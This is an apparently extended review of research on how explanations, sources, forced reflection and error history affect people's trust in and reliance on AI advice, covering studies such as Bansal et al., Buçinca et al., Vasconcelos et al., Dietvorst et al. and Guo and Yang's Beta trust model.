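The wording of an explanation was more useful than its length. People were much less confident in an answer introduced with "I am not sure" than in one introduced with "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues therefore reanalysed only the cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In those cases, people estimated the model's accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones than with ordinary explanations. Such wording helps because, like the informative voice in the submarine experiment, it changes with the reliability of the advice.

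This was a simulation, though, and no participant used an assistant whose wording consistently matched its confidence. The matching wording also didn't increase the number of academic questions people answered correctly. They could recognize a doubtful answer but usually didn't know a better one. The method also depends on a model's internal confidence being informative about whether its answers are correct.

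### Describing a system's limits in advance

Designers can also explain a system before people start to use it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) registered their hypotheses beforehand and tested this in an experiment with 418 people in the UK. Participants evaluated 15 predictions by a system that judged from a photograph whether a skin lesion was a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Each prediction came with scores for how likely melanoma was and how reliable the prediction was, and a map of the parts of the image that influenced the prediction.

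Everyone saw the same explanations, but the introduction differed between groups. One group saw no examples. Three others saw two confident predictions, two unconfident ones, or one of each. A fifth group saw one of each and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of a lesion could greatly change the prediction.

The hypothesis was that learning about this weakness would improve calibration. Ventura and colleagues report that an introduction describing the weakness was the only kind that had a reliable effect, and only on ratings of individual predictions. Scores on a general questionnaire about trust in the system did not differ once the researchers accounted for people's prior attitudes.

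The group that learned about the system's weakness trusted its predictions about 6 points more on a 100-point scale than the group without examples, though one might expect knowing about a weakness to lower trust. Perhaps the disclosure made the system seem honest, or the longer introduction made it seem more familiar.

The results don't show that the disclosure itself caused the increase. The other three groups also reported more trust than the group without examples, by about 3 to 4.5 points, though none of these differences was significant. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mixture of examples but was not told about the weakness. That difference was only about 2 points and could easily be due to chance. The introduction as a whole may have raised trust a little, with the disclosure adding little or nothing.

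The evidence on calibration is also mixed. The researchers compared people's ratings with six measures of the system's performance. The group that learned about the weakness differed significantly from the group without examples on three of the six.

Which 15 cases a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, and the introduction explained about another 3%. Ventura and colleagues infer that experience with particular predictions matters more than advance information. But part of that 31% may only reflect how calibration was measured. If everyone rated their trust at 70, people whose cases were 70% right would look perfectly calibrated and people whose cases were 50% right would be off by 20 points, even though experience had changed nobody's rating. The set of cases explained only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

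Participants also never learned which predictions were right, so they had little chance to correct their trust. The researchers found no sign that calibration improved over the 15 cases, but they could not fit a reliable model to test this directly.

Explaining the technology in general terms may do even less. In an experiment on health questions reported in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), explaining how language models work had no significant effect on people's confidence in their decisions about whether to rely on one. The effect on trust was not quite significant in the main analysis (*p* = 0.071) and barely significant in a second (*p* = 0.046), which suggests that any effect was small. People can understand how language models work in general without knowing whether a particular answer about a medicine is wrong.

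### Showing detail only on request

One compromise is to give a short explanation and let users open a longer one. Three papers suggest versions of this, but none tested it. Kizilcec suggests giving users the option to learn more about a system. Kulesza and colleagues propose starting with the reason for one recommendation and letting users open a general explanation of the method. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding a model's workings until users ask to see them.

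Showing details only on request would spare most users a long text and might prevent the distraction found in the apartment experiments, while still letting people check a recommendation when they want to. But people have to realize that they need more information. Someone who hasn't noticed that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms has no reason to open the formula. If Kizilcec is right that people mostly examine explanations when a result disappoints them, they also won't open the details when a wrong recommendation is the one they hoped for.

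People may not read even useful detail. Kulesza's participants seldom referred to the general account of the music recommender, although it was on the table in front of them. Half of those who did described the process correctly. Similarly, many participants in the chatbot experiment with six factual questions never checked an answer on an ordinary web page.

Opening a more detailed explanation doesn't guarantee a better decision either. A disappointed student who asked for the original grades would see the same information that lowered trust in Kizilcec's experiment. A long explanation might also reassure someone who was unsure about a chatbot's answer, even if the answer was wrong.

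The apartment warning points to a better approach, in which the system points out a specific fact when it matters, so users don't have to know when to ask. But the system has to recognize unusual cases, which the researchers in that experiment had chosen in advance. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to find these cases, though it would miss some and raise some false alarms.

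To test whether detail on request works, researchers would need to randomly assign people to a short explanation, a full one, or a short one with a button for more. They should then compare the whole groups, including people who never press the button, because those who press it may be more sceptical to begin with.

### Why no single length is best

| Experiment | What the fuller version added | Outcome | Effect of more detail |
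|---|---|---|---|
| Kizilcec | The grading method, then the original grades | Trust after a disappointing grade | Highest in the middle |
| Kulesza and colleagues | More parts of the system, described more truthfully | Understanding, and trust in the explanations | Highest with the fullest version |
| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | The model's formula | Correction of a large mistake | Less correction, unless people estimated first or saw a warning |
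| Steyvers and colleagues | More reasons for the answer | Confidence, and telling right from wrong | More confidence, no better judgement |
| Ventura and colleagues | Examples and a known weakness | Trust and calibration | Slightly more trust, unclear effect on calibration |

These results can't be placed on one scale from too little detail to too much, because the studies never varied the amount of detail alone. Kizilcec's fullest version added a new kind of information, and Kulesza's was more truthful as well as more complete. Kizilcec's middle version might have done best because it described a fair procedure. If so, a much longer description of the same procedure could have worked equally well.

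The best amount of explanation also depends on the goal. Seeing the apartment formula helped people predict the model's output but made them worse at correcting its mistake. A designer who tested only understanding would therefore have chosen to show the formula.

The kind of detail can matter more than the quantity. Łajewska and Balog (2026), in *Trust Me on This*, had people choose the more trustworthy of two answers from a system that looks up documents, then choose again after seeing an explanation with each. Naming the sources raised trust more than any other kind of explanation for factual or technical questions, but people largely ignored it for subjective ones.

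Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested length more directly by showing people a model's reasoning either in full or in summary. They used exam problems that most participants could not solve. People who saw the full reasoning accepted 75% of the model's right answers and 54% of its wrong ones. Those who saw a summary accepted 66% and 51%. Each group had only 25 people, who judged eight answers each, so both differences could be due to chance.

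People found the summary helpful in 64% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the full reasoning. They found an explanation helpful most often (83%) when a different model had written it afterwards to defend the answer, even though it did not record how the first model had reached that answer.

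## Whether explanations help people reject wrong advice

People may find an explanation helpful without becoming better at judging the answer. A stricter test is whether the explanation widens the gap between how often they accept right advice and how often they accept wrong advice.

Users' accuracy alone doesn't show whether explanations help them reject wrong advice, because it can rise even when they accept more wrong recommendations. If an agent is right 80 times out of 100 and its explanations make users 10 percentage points more likely to accept any recommendation, they will accept 8 more right recommendations and 2 more wrong ones. On two-option questions, this raises their accuracy by 6 percentage points.

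*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) argues that much of the early evidence for explanations came from tasks where the system was more accurate than people. In Lai and Tan's fake hotel review task, for example, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the system's help, but the system scored 87% by itself. Anything that made people defer to it more often would have improved their results.

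### When people and the AI are equally accurate

Bansal and colleagues therefore recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks at which the AI was about as accurate as they were. In two tasks, participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, and people in pilot studies scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews without help. The third task used questions from a law school admission test, on which the AI scored 65% and people scored 67%.

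Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the law questions. Participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Those judging reviews earned a bonus only if they beat the AI's accuracy, so they could not earn it by always accepting the AI's advice.

With just the AI's recommendation and confidence score, people and AI together were more accurate than either alone. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% by themselves and 89% with this help. Those who also saw highlighted words scored 88%. Adding an explanation did not significantly improve accuracy in any of the tasks, even when a researcher, rather than software, chose the highlighted phrases.

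This average combined two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice in both cases. But when the AI was wrong about a book review, people were about 5 points more accurate with the explanation than without it. Most people working alone got those reviews right, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants learned to rely on the AI less after seeing it make such obvious mistakes.

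The researchers also tested an explanation that changed with the AI's confidence. When the AI was unsure, it presented evidence for its two most likely answers instead of only the top one. People then agreed with these uncertain recommendations less often, as intended, but their accuracy did not significantly improve.

Few participants seem to have used the explanations to catch errors. In a sample of participants' accounts of how they had used the AI, about 42% mentioned using the explanations, but only 5% described checking the AI's reasoning, while 9% described using the highlights to read faster.

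### The average effect on accuracy

Two meta-analyses of experiments of this kind produced almost the same estimate. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) estimated that adding explanations to AI advice raised accuracy by *d* = 0.07. With only 999 observations, the confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the true effect could be a modest benefit or a small harm.

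*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI stands for explainable AI) pooled results from 7,706 participants and found an effect of 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.16. The larger sample made the result statistically significant, but the effect is still tiny. Scores on the beer reviews had a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points, so an effect of this size would change them by roughly half a point.

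Even the overall estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from unclear methods of assigning people to groups. The average effect was 0.28 in high-risk studies and 0.05 in low-risk ones. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. The kind of explanation made no significant difference, whether it showed which features had influenced the AI, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the recommendation.

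By contrast, AI advice with an explanation was much better than no help. Schemmer and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.59 and Haag at 0.52, so nearly all of the benefit comes from the advice itself. The two analyses share some experiments, so Haag's is a more precise estimate, not an independent confirmation.

Both analyses measured the share of correct decisions, not how well people told right advice from wrong. An average near zero could mean that explanations have no effect, that they help when the advice is right and hurt when it is wrong, as they did for the beer reviews, or that they help in some tasks and not in others. The 2022 analysis estimated that the true effect in a new experiment could lie between −0.59 and 0.74.

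### Making people think before they accept advice

Explanations might fail partly because people don't read them closely. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) borrowed a remedy from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses are meant to stop doctors from settling on their first idea. They call such measures cognitive forcing functions.

The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals. For each meal, they had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the ingredients and suggested replacements, with figures for flavour and carbohydrates. On a quarter of the meals, it failed to recognize the ingredient that people should have replaced, and recommended replacing a different one. People could have noticed the omission by comparing its list of ingredients with the picture.

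Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs intended to make them think: they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds for the advice, or click a button to see it. The table shows how well people chose which ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Designs that encouraged thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
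| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The thinking designs reduced overreliance from 64% to 48%, but people were still far less accurate on those meals than they would have been without the AI. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

Overall accuracy hardly changed because people also benefited less from right advice, which was three times as common as wrong advice. Judging by the figures, the share of correct choices when the AI was right fell from about 72% to 67%. The thinking designs still passed the test at the start of this section, since they reduced acceptance of wrong advice much more than acceptance of right advice. This trade-off could be worthwhile where accepting one error does more damage than missing several good suggestions,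 as in prescribing a drug.

The researchers also conclude that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence for this is weaker than their summary suggests. People did rate the thinking designs as more complex, but the differences in trust (3.72 against 3.91 out of 5) and in wanting to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78) were not statistically significant. The conclusion rests mainly on correlations. Participants who trusted or liked the system more were also worse at catching its errors, but that could be because people who missed the errors had no reason to rate the system lower.

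Such designs might mainly help people who enjoy hard thinking. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement. But both groups improved by similar amounts at choosing which ingredient to remove, from 8% to 29% correct among those who enjoy hard thinking and from 9% to 26% among the rest.

Like the compulsory verification button in Liao and Sundar's chatbot experiment, these designs require extra effort from people on every answer, including the right ones. People would need to make that effort less often if an explanation made errors easier to find.

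### When checking is worth the effort

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that overreliance is partly a choice about effort. People can do the task themselves, check the AI's advice or simply accept it. An explanation that takes as much work to read as the task takes to do gives them no new reason to check. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

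One experiment used mazes, because following a marked path is far easier than finding one. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI named the correct one 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback first, but did not learn whether their later answers were right.

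In the first of five studies, with 340 people, the highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes (10 by 10 squares) but reduced overreliance in large ones (50 by 50). The estimated reduction in large mazes was 1.74, apparently in log-odds. If so, someone who would otherwise accept half of the wrong suggestions would accept about 15% of them with the path. The researchers did not find the benefit they had predicted in medium-sized mazes, but the interval around that estimate was wide enough to include a substantial effect.

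The second study changed how hard the explanation was to use. Some people read the path as a list of directions ("left, left, up") instead of seeing it on the maze. The list contained the same information but took more work to follow, and people who had it overrelied as much as people with no explanation. There was therefore no sign in this study that merely being given an explanation reassured people.

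In a study of 114 people, participants accepted fewer of an AI's wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned one cent. In another study, 76 people chose between solving a maze for full pay with only the AI's suggestion and solving it for less pay with an explanation too. They gave up more pay for an explanation when the maze was harder, and when the explanation was a highlighted path rather than written directions.

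A simple formula illustrates the account, although it does not come from the paper. Checking is worth the effort if

(1 − *p*) × *s* × *V* > *c*

where *p* is the chance the user gives the advice of being right, *s* is the chance that checking would reveal an error, *V* is what the user gains by avoiding the error, and *c* is the effort of checking, in the same units as *V*. Suppose that *p* is 0.8, *s* is 0.5 and *V* is 10. The expected gain from checking is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 10, or 1.0.

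| | Expected gain | Effort | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.0 | 1.5 | No |
| The explanation halves the effort | 1.0 | 0.75 | Yes |
| It also raises *p* to 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.75 | No |

In the last row, the explanation makes checking easier but also reassures the user so much that they don't check. With the effort at 0.75, checking stops being worthwhile once *p* passes 0.85. An explanation that makes errors more visible raises *s* instead of lowering the effort. At an *s* of 0.9, checking would be worthwhile even at the original effort of 1.5.

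Whether the user in the last row has made a mistake depends on how accurate the agent is. If it really is right 95% of the time, accepting its advice unchecked is sensible, even though the user will accept some wrong advice. If it is right only 80% of the time, the explanation has caused overreliance. The formula also ignores that a person who finds an error may not know the right answer, and that a careless check may lead someone to reject good advice.

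The maze studies tested effort and stakes, but they provide little evidence about whether explanations change *p*. The researchers deliberately avoided anything likely to affect trust, such as stating the AI's accuracy. Their explanations were also ideal, because the path showed every error. In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But a real system that could mark its own errors this precisely could usually correct them.

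Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that their account explains the earlier failures, because the reviews in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues were too easy for explanations to save much effort, and the arguments for the law questions were too hard to check. This is plausible, but it is easy to call a task too easy or an explanation too hard after seeing the result. A better test would measure in advance how much effort it takes to do each task and to check each explanation, then use those measurements to predict which explanations will help.

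### Explanations, sources and contradictions

A chatbot's explanation of its answer is usually harder to check than a path through a maze. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared such explanations with links to sources. Opening a source takes effort, but it can reveal an error even to someone who knows nothing about the subject.

The 308 participants each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional assistant called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the answers were wrong. Every answer, right or wrong, came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. The links led to real, relevant pages that were generally accurate. Participants did not learn which answers were right. The final column of the table averages participants' accuracy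 when Theta was right and when it was wrong.

| What came with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Participants correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Without support, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually seemed more plausible.

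Explanations made people accept more right answers and more wrong ones. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference could be due to chance. Sources made people accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources reversed most of the drop in acceptance of wrong answers. The explanation may have raised *p* in the formula enough to cancel much of the benefit of the sources.

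Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a link answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. Those who opened links also spent a little over two minutes on each question, about twice as long as the others. People chose whether to click, so some of the difference in accuracy may come from differences between the two groups. Most people who opened an accurate source still gave the wrong answer, perhaps because they didn't read far enough.

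Links are unlikely to help as much when web pages disagree, as they did in the six-question experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contained a contradiction. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did, and people accepted 70% of those answers, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent explanations. In one case, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which means only about half live there.

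This suggests that an explanation can help people reject an answer when its flaws are visible. But the contradictions arose by chance in three questions, which people may have found easier for other reasons. The effect was also small, since even when the explanation contradicted the answer, people accepted the answer seven times out of ten. A better chatbot would contradict itself less often, so users would see this clue less, though they would also have fewer errors to catch.

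### Quiz experts and their AI team-mates

Skilled people who care about the result may do much better. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran quiz tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with 16 AI agents. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now well behind the best available. Writers designed the questions to be hard for both people and AI.

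The tournaments separated the decision to let an agent answer for the team from the decision to accept its advice. In one kind of round, players and agents competed to answer first, and a team lost points for interrupting with a wrong answer. Teams could not review an agent's answer before the agent gave it, but they could mute the agent for the rest of the game. In the other kind, the players agreed on an answer, saw two agents' answers with confidence scores and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

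Muting was generally a good decision, but teams timed it badly. The researchers estimated that eight of the nine teams scored more than they would have with their agents active throughout. Teams muted an agent later than ideal in 73% of cases, often after it had already lost them points, and much too early in 18%. Explanations could not help when players delegated, because players had to rely on the agent's record.

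Players used the agents' answers well when they could see them first. Their own first guesses were right 43% of the time and a randomly chosen agent was right 59% of the time, but the teams' final answers were right 82% of the time. Players who started with a correct answer switched to an agent's wrong one only 1.7% of the time. When a correct suggestion could have helped, players failed to take it 3.9% of the time.

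The 1.7% figure leaves out many cases where players accepted wrong advice. In about half of all decisions, the players had no answer of their own or little confidence in it. They adopted an agent's answer in 96% of these decisions, and the AI was right in 73% of the cases where they did. So they probably accepted wrong advice in around 13% of all decisions. They may have had nothing better to go on, but these errors still matter to a user who wants correct answers.

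A researcher who watched the recordings attributed only 4% of revised answers to explanations, compared with 55% to agreement between the agents and 35% to the players' own knowledge. An agent's agreement with the players could also mislead them. When one agent repeated the players' wrong answer and the other had the right one, teams failed to switch 64.5% of the time.

Some explanations did seem to help. Players abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Explanations that showed a good understanding of the question tended to accompany correct answers, but quotations and similar wording influenced players more. Evidence from the question was the only leading feature that predicted both whether an answer was correct and whether players chose it.

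These are correlations, and agents that cited clues well may also have been more accurate. The players also had several advantages over an ordinary chatbot user: they were experts, committed to an answer first, could compare two agents, and saw how the agents performed over many questions. When the agents disagreed, the share of cases in which teams picked the right one rose from 27% to 75% over successive rounds. The experiment can't show which advantage mattered most.

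### Whether an explanation has to be faithful

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, make a more basic objection to earning trust through post-hoc explanations, which describe a complex model's behaviour with a second, simpler account. They argue that if this account matched the model completely, the model would no longer be a mystery and would not need a separate explanation. So a post-hoc explanation either misrepresents the model or leaves users unable to tell whether it does. They recommend that qualified experts instead test a system's predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes.

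If they are right, such explanations can't help users judge when to trust a model, at least not by showing how it works. The objection applies most strongly to explanations like the highlighted words in the beer reviews. Readers can't tell whether the highlighted words are the ones the model used, and sensible highlights can accompany a wrong answer.

Whether an explanation reflects how the AI reached its answer matters less when users can check the explanation's claims. Someone who sees a path go through a wall knows that the suggested exit is wrong, however the AI chose it. Similarly, Theta's population figures disproved its answer whether or not it had used them. Such an explanation only has to be accurate about the maze or the facts, not about the model's reasoning.

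The successful cases are therefore closer to the testing that Afroogh and colleagues recommend than to an account of a model's inner workings. They show that explanations can help people rely on AI appropriately, but not that they usually do, since the clearest success came from a maze in which every error was visible.

These findings also don't show that explanations calibrate trust as well as reliance. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, sources without an explanation raised people's confidence in their final answers by about 1 point out of 7 when Theta was right and by half a point when it was wrong. People with sources rejected more of Theta's errors, but about two-thirds of them still got those questions wrong, and as a group they were more confident in their answers.

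## How errors lower trust and how it recovers

Users can also judge an agent by its record, if they find out which of its earlier answers were right. The best-known research on how people respond to such a record is about statistical forecasts. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) tested whether people become reluctant to use a statistical model after seeing it make mistakes, even when a human forecaster makes larger ones. They named this reluctance "algorithm aversion".

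### Choosing between a model and a person

In the first of the five studies, 361 people played a business school admissions officer. They read facts about past students, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how well each had done, as a percentile of the class. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true result after each. Another saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a third made their own forecasts and saw both the model's and the true results, and the fourth had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

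The model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for people's own. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not. The same happened in two studies that asked people to rank US states by airline passengers, and in one where the alternative was another participant's forecasts. Across all five studies, 610 of the 741 people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model outperform the human. These people still chose the model less often than people who had not seen its results, although the difference in the smaller airline study could be due to chance.

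The effect was much weaker when the model had a larger advantage over people. In the first study, the model's average error was 23 percentiles and people's was 27, and the reported statistics imply a correlation of about 0.38 between seeing both sets of forecasts and rejecting the model. In the airline studies, the model's errors were about half the size of people's, and the correlations were only 0.12 and 0.15. People may therefore take some account of how much better a model is, though the two tasks also differed in other ways.

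The table shows how confident people were in each forecaster, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Saw neither | Saw own forecasts | Saw model's forecasts | Saw both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: confidence in the model | 3.04 | 3.17 | 2.49 | 2.63 |
| First study: confidence in themselves | 2.70 | 2.47 | 2.60 | 2.66 |
| Larger airline study: confidence in the model | 3.75 | 3.61 | 3.34 | 3.36 |
| Larger airline study: confidence in themselves | 2.92 | 2.78 | 2.83 | 2.90 |

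The researchers had described the model as sophisticated, but in the first study fewer than one in five of its forecasts were close enough to earn a dollar. Anyone who had expected better was right to lose confidence in it, but it was still a mistake to choose a forecaster that was even worse.

Lower confidence also doesn't fully explain that choice. In the larger airline study, people who had seen the model's forecasts were still about half a point more confident in the model than in themselves, but they were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't seen the forecasts. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human.

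### When algorithm aversion holds

These results don't show that people dislike algorithms in general. Before seeing any forecasts, Dietvorst's participants had more confidence in the model than in themselves. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, the people who gave more weight to an algorithm's advice also had not seen it make a mistake. But errors are not the only reason for aversion. Logg and colleagues cite studies in which people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes. *Humans' Use of AI Assistance* reports that participants strongly preferred human help to AI help when they earned rewards for good performance, and that framing the task differently could reduce this preference.

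Dietvorst and colleagues' 2015 experiments also offered a stricter choice than most real ones, because people had to accept all of the model's forecasts or none. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found in three later studies that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can usually do this by accepting part of an answer and changing the rest. The 2015 results may therefore overstate how readily people abandon an agent after an error.

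Errors also lower trust when people receive advice from a human expert working with an AI assistant. In *Implications of AI Involvement for Trust in Expert Advisory Workflows* (2026), whether the advice contained errors affected trust more than any other factor in the experiment. Errors also made the expert seem less knowledgeable.

### A model of trust after each success and failure

Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence once, near the end of each study, so their results don't show how trust changes from one error to the next. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed a formula for these changes that was meant to reproduce three findings from earlier research: a person's trust depends on their trust a moment before, failures usually change trust more than successes do, and trust stabilizes as the person gains experience with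 the same system.

Their model represents a person's trust as a Beta distribution, which is a curve showing how likely each value between 0 and 1 is. Two numbers, *a* and *b*, determine its shape, and the predicted level of trust is its mean:

trust = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The starting values of *a* and *b* represent the person's attitude before they see the system work. Guo and Yang estimated the starting values and the two weights for each person, and found that failures weighed more than successes for most people.

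Suppose someone starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2, and a success has a weight of 1 and a failure a weight of 4. These numbers are only illustrative.

| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 6 | 0.57 |
| After 5 more successes | 13 | 6 | 0.68 |
| After 10 more successes | 18 | 6 | 0.75 |
| After 16 more successes | 24 | 6 | 0.80 |

One failure lowers trust by 0.23, and it takes 16 successes to restore it. About half of the recovery comes in the first five. *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering From Large Language Model Trust Violations* found a curve of roughly this shape in an experiment with a language model. In it, 68 people saw answers to 20 trivia questions, with an error on the third. Their trust dropped at once and then recovered logarithmically, quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

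A second failure at the end of the table would lower trust by only 0.09, to 24/34 (0.71), because the person would by then have much more evidence about the system.

The formula also shows that a large fall in trust after an error doesn't prove that people give failures too much weight. If both weights were 1, a failure at the start would still lower trust by 0.07, while a success would raise it by only 0.02, because someone who already expects success learns little from another one.

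If the system's reliability is constant, trust eventually settles at a fixed level:

long-run trust = *r* × *s* / (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

Here *r* is the share of tasks on which the system succeeds, *s* is the weight of a success and *f* is the weight of a failure. With the weights in the example, trust in a system that is right 90% of the time settles at about 0.69. To keep trust at 0.80, the system would have to be right about 94% of the time. If a person's trust rating represents how often they expect the system to be right, giving failures extra weight makes the person permanently underestimate its success rate. But a rating of 0.69 may not mean that the person expects success 69% of the time.

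Guo and Yang tested the model on data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones that reported possible threats. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. The model's predictions had a typical error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models.

This result is less impressive than it sounds because the model received each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. When it received only every 25th rating, the error rose to 0.085. Guo and Yang also did not compare the model with the simplest prediction, that trust stays at its last reported level. The model fit some people poorly. Four almost always reported very low trust, and others' ratings swung much more than the drones' performance would explain.

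The model treats every result as either a success or a failure, so a trivial slip counts as much as a disaster. It assumes that the system never improves or gets worse, and that users learn each result immediately. Old results keep their full weight, and the formula doesn't include how hard the task was or why the system failed. It also predicts the trust people report, not whether they accept the next recommendation. *TIP* (2023) extends the approach to teams, where people's trust in a robot also depends on what their teammates think of it.

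### Early and late errors

The Beta model predicts that an early failure lowers trust more than one that follows a run of successes. The order doesn't affect the final level of trust, because the formula only adds up successes and failures. In the example, a failure on the first trial lowers trust from 0.80 to 0.57, and the 16 successes that follow raise it back to 0.80. If the 16 successes come first, trust rises to 0.92 and the failure then lowers it to 0.80.

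Some evidence supports the smaller fall. In *The Trust Recovery Journey*, Kahr, Rooks and colleagues (2024) had 208 people judge 14 legal cases before and after getting advice from an AI system. Trust fell significantly after both early and late errors, then recovered quickly. Reliance fell significantly only after early errors, and it also recovered. The researchers conclude that a good record makes people more tolerant of an occasional mistake. That is plausible, but a significant fall in one group and a non-significant fall in the other don't by themselves show that the falls differ.

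A good record doesn't always protect trust. In *The Development of Overtrust*, a 2021 simulation, participants imagined a 28-day jungle trip during which a robot fed their pet at home. Average trust rose from 5.0 to 7.8 out of 10 over three successful weeks, then fell to 3.4 when the robot malfunctioned in the fourth. To produce this fall, the Beta model would have to give the malfunction about 1.3 times the combined weight of everything before it, including the person's initial attitude. An unfed pet is more serious than a bad estimate, so the fall probably reflects the error's severity more than its timing, though no group experienced an early malfunction for comparison.

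A student project described by the Berlin University Alliance found that people rated an AI system as more trustworthy when its error had come early than when it had come late, though the weight they gave its advice did not differ. The ratings are the opposite of what one might expect from *The Trust Recovery Journey*, but the two results may be compatible. If participants rated the system at the end, those who saw an early error had more time to regain trust. An early error could therefore lower trust more at first and still leave it higher at the end, if people give more weight to recent results than to old ones. The Beta model can't represent this because it weights old and recent results equally.

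### Easy tasks and systems that seem able to learn

How much an error lowers trust also depends on what people think caused it. If the task was hard, they can blame the task. If they think the system can learn, they may expect it not to repeat the mistake. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* (Candrian and Scherer, 2023) tested both ideas in three experiments.

Participants made 12 forecasts with advice from a system. The advice was nearly perfect for the first five rounds, wrong by about 20% in the sixth, and nearly perfect again afterwards. Participants learned the right answer each time and rated their confidence in the system's forecasts from 0 to 100. Half read that the system was "AI" and could learn from data, while the others read that it was "algorithmic" and followed fixed rules. Both groups received the same advice.

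| Experiment | People | Trust in "AI" after the error | Trust in "algorithm" after the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' grades | 286 | 67.1 | 57.1 |
| Stock and cryptocurrency prices | 657 | 67.1 | 62.7 |
| Stock prices | 561 | 64.7 | 60.2 |

The differences in the second and third experiments are small (*d* about 0.2). They remained after the researchers adjusted for people's trust just before the error, so a better first impression of "AI" doesn't fully explain them. In the grades experiment, trust in the "AI" system also recovered faster, by about 2.4 points per round compared with 1.6 for the "algorithm".

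The likely reason is that people expected the rule-based system to repeat its mistake. They rated a similar error as 1.1 points more likely to happen again than with the "AI" system, on a 7-point scale. That makes sense if the descriptions are true, since a program with fixed rules will give the same wrong answer in the same circumstances. But both groups had received the same advice, so the extra trust in the "AI" system was not justified. A company could use the label to keep users after an error without improving the system.

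Candrian and Scherer accept that participants may have responded to the descriptions rather than to the words "AI" and "algorithm". The experiments therefore don't show what would happen if a company changed only the name of its product.

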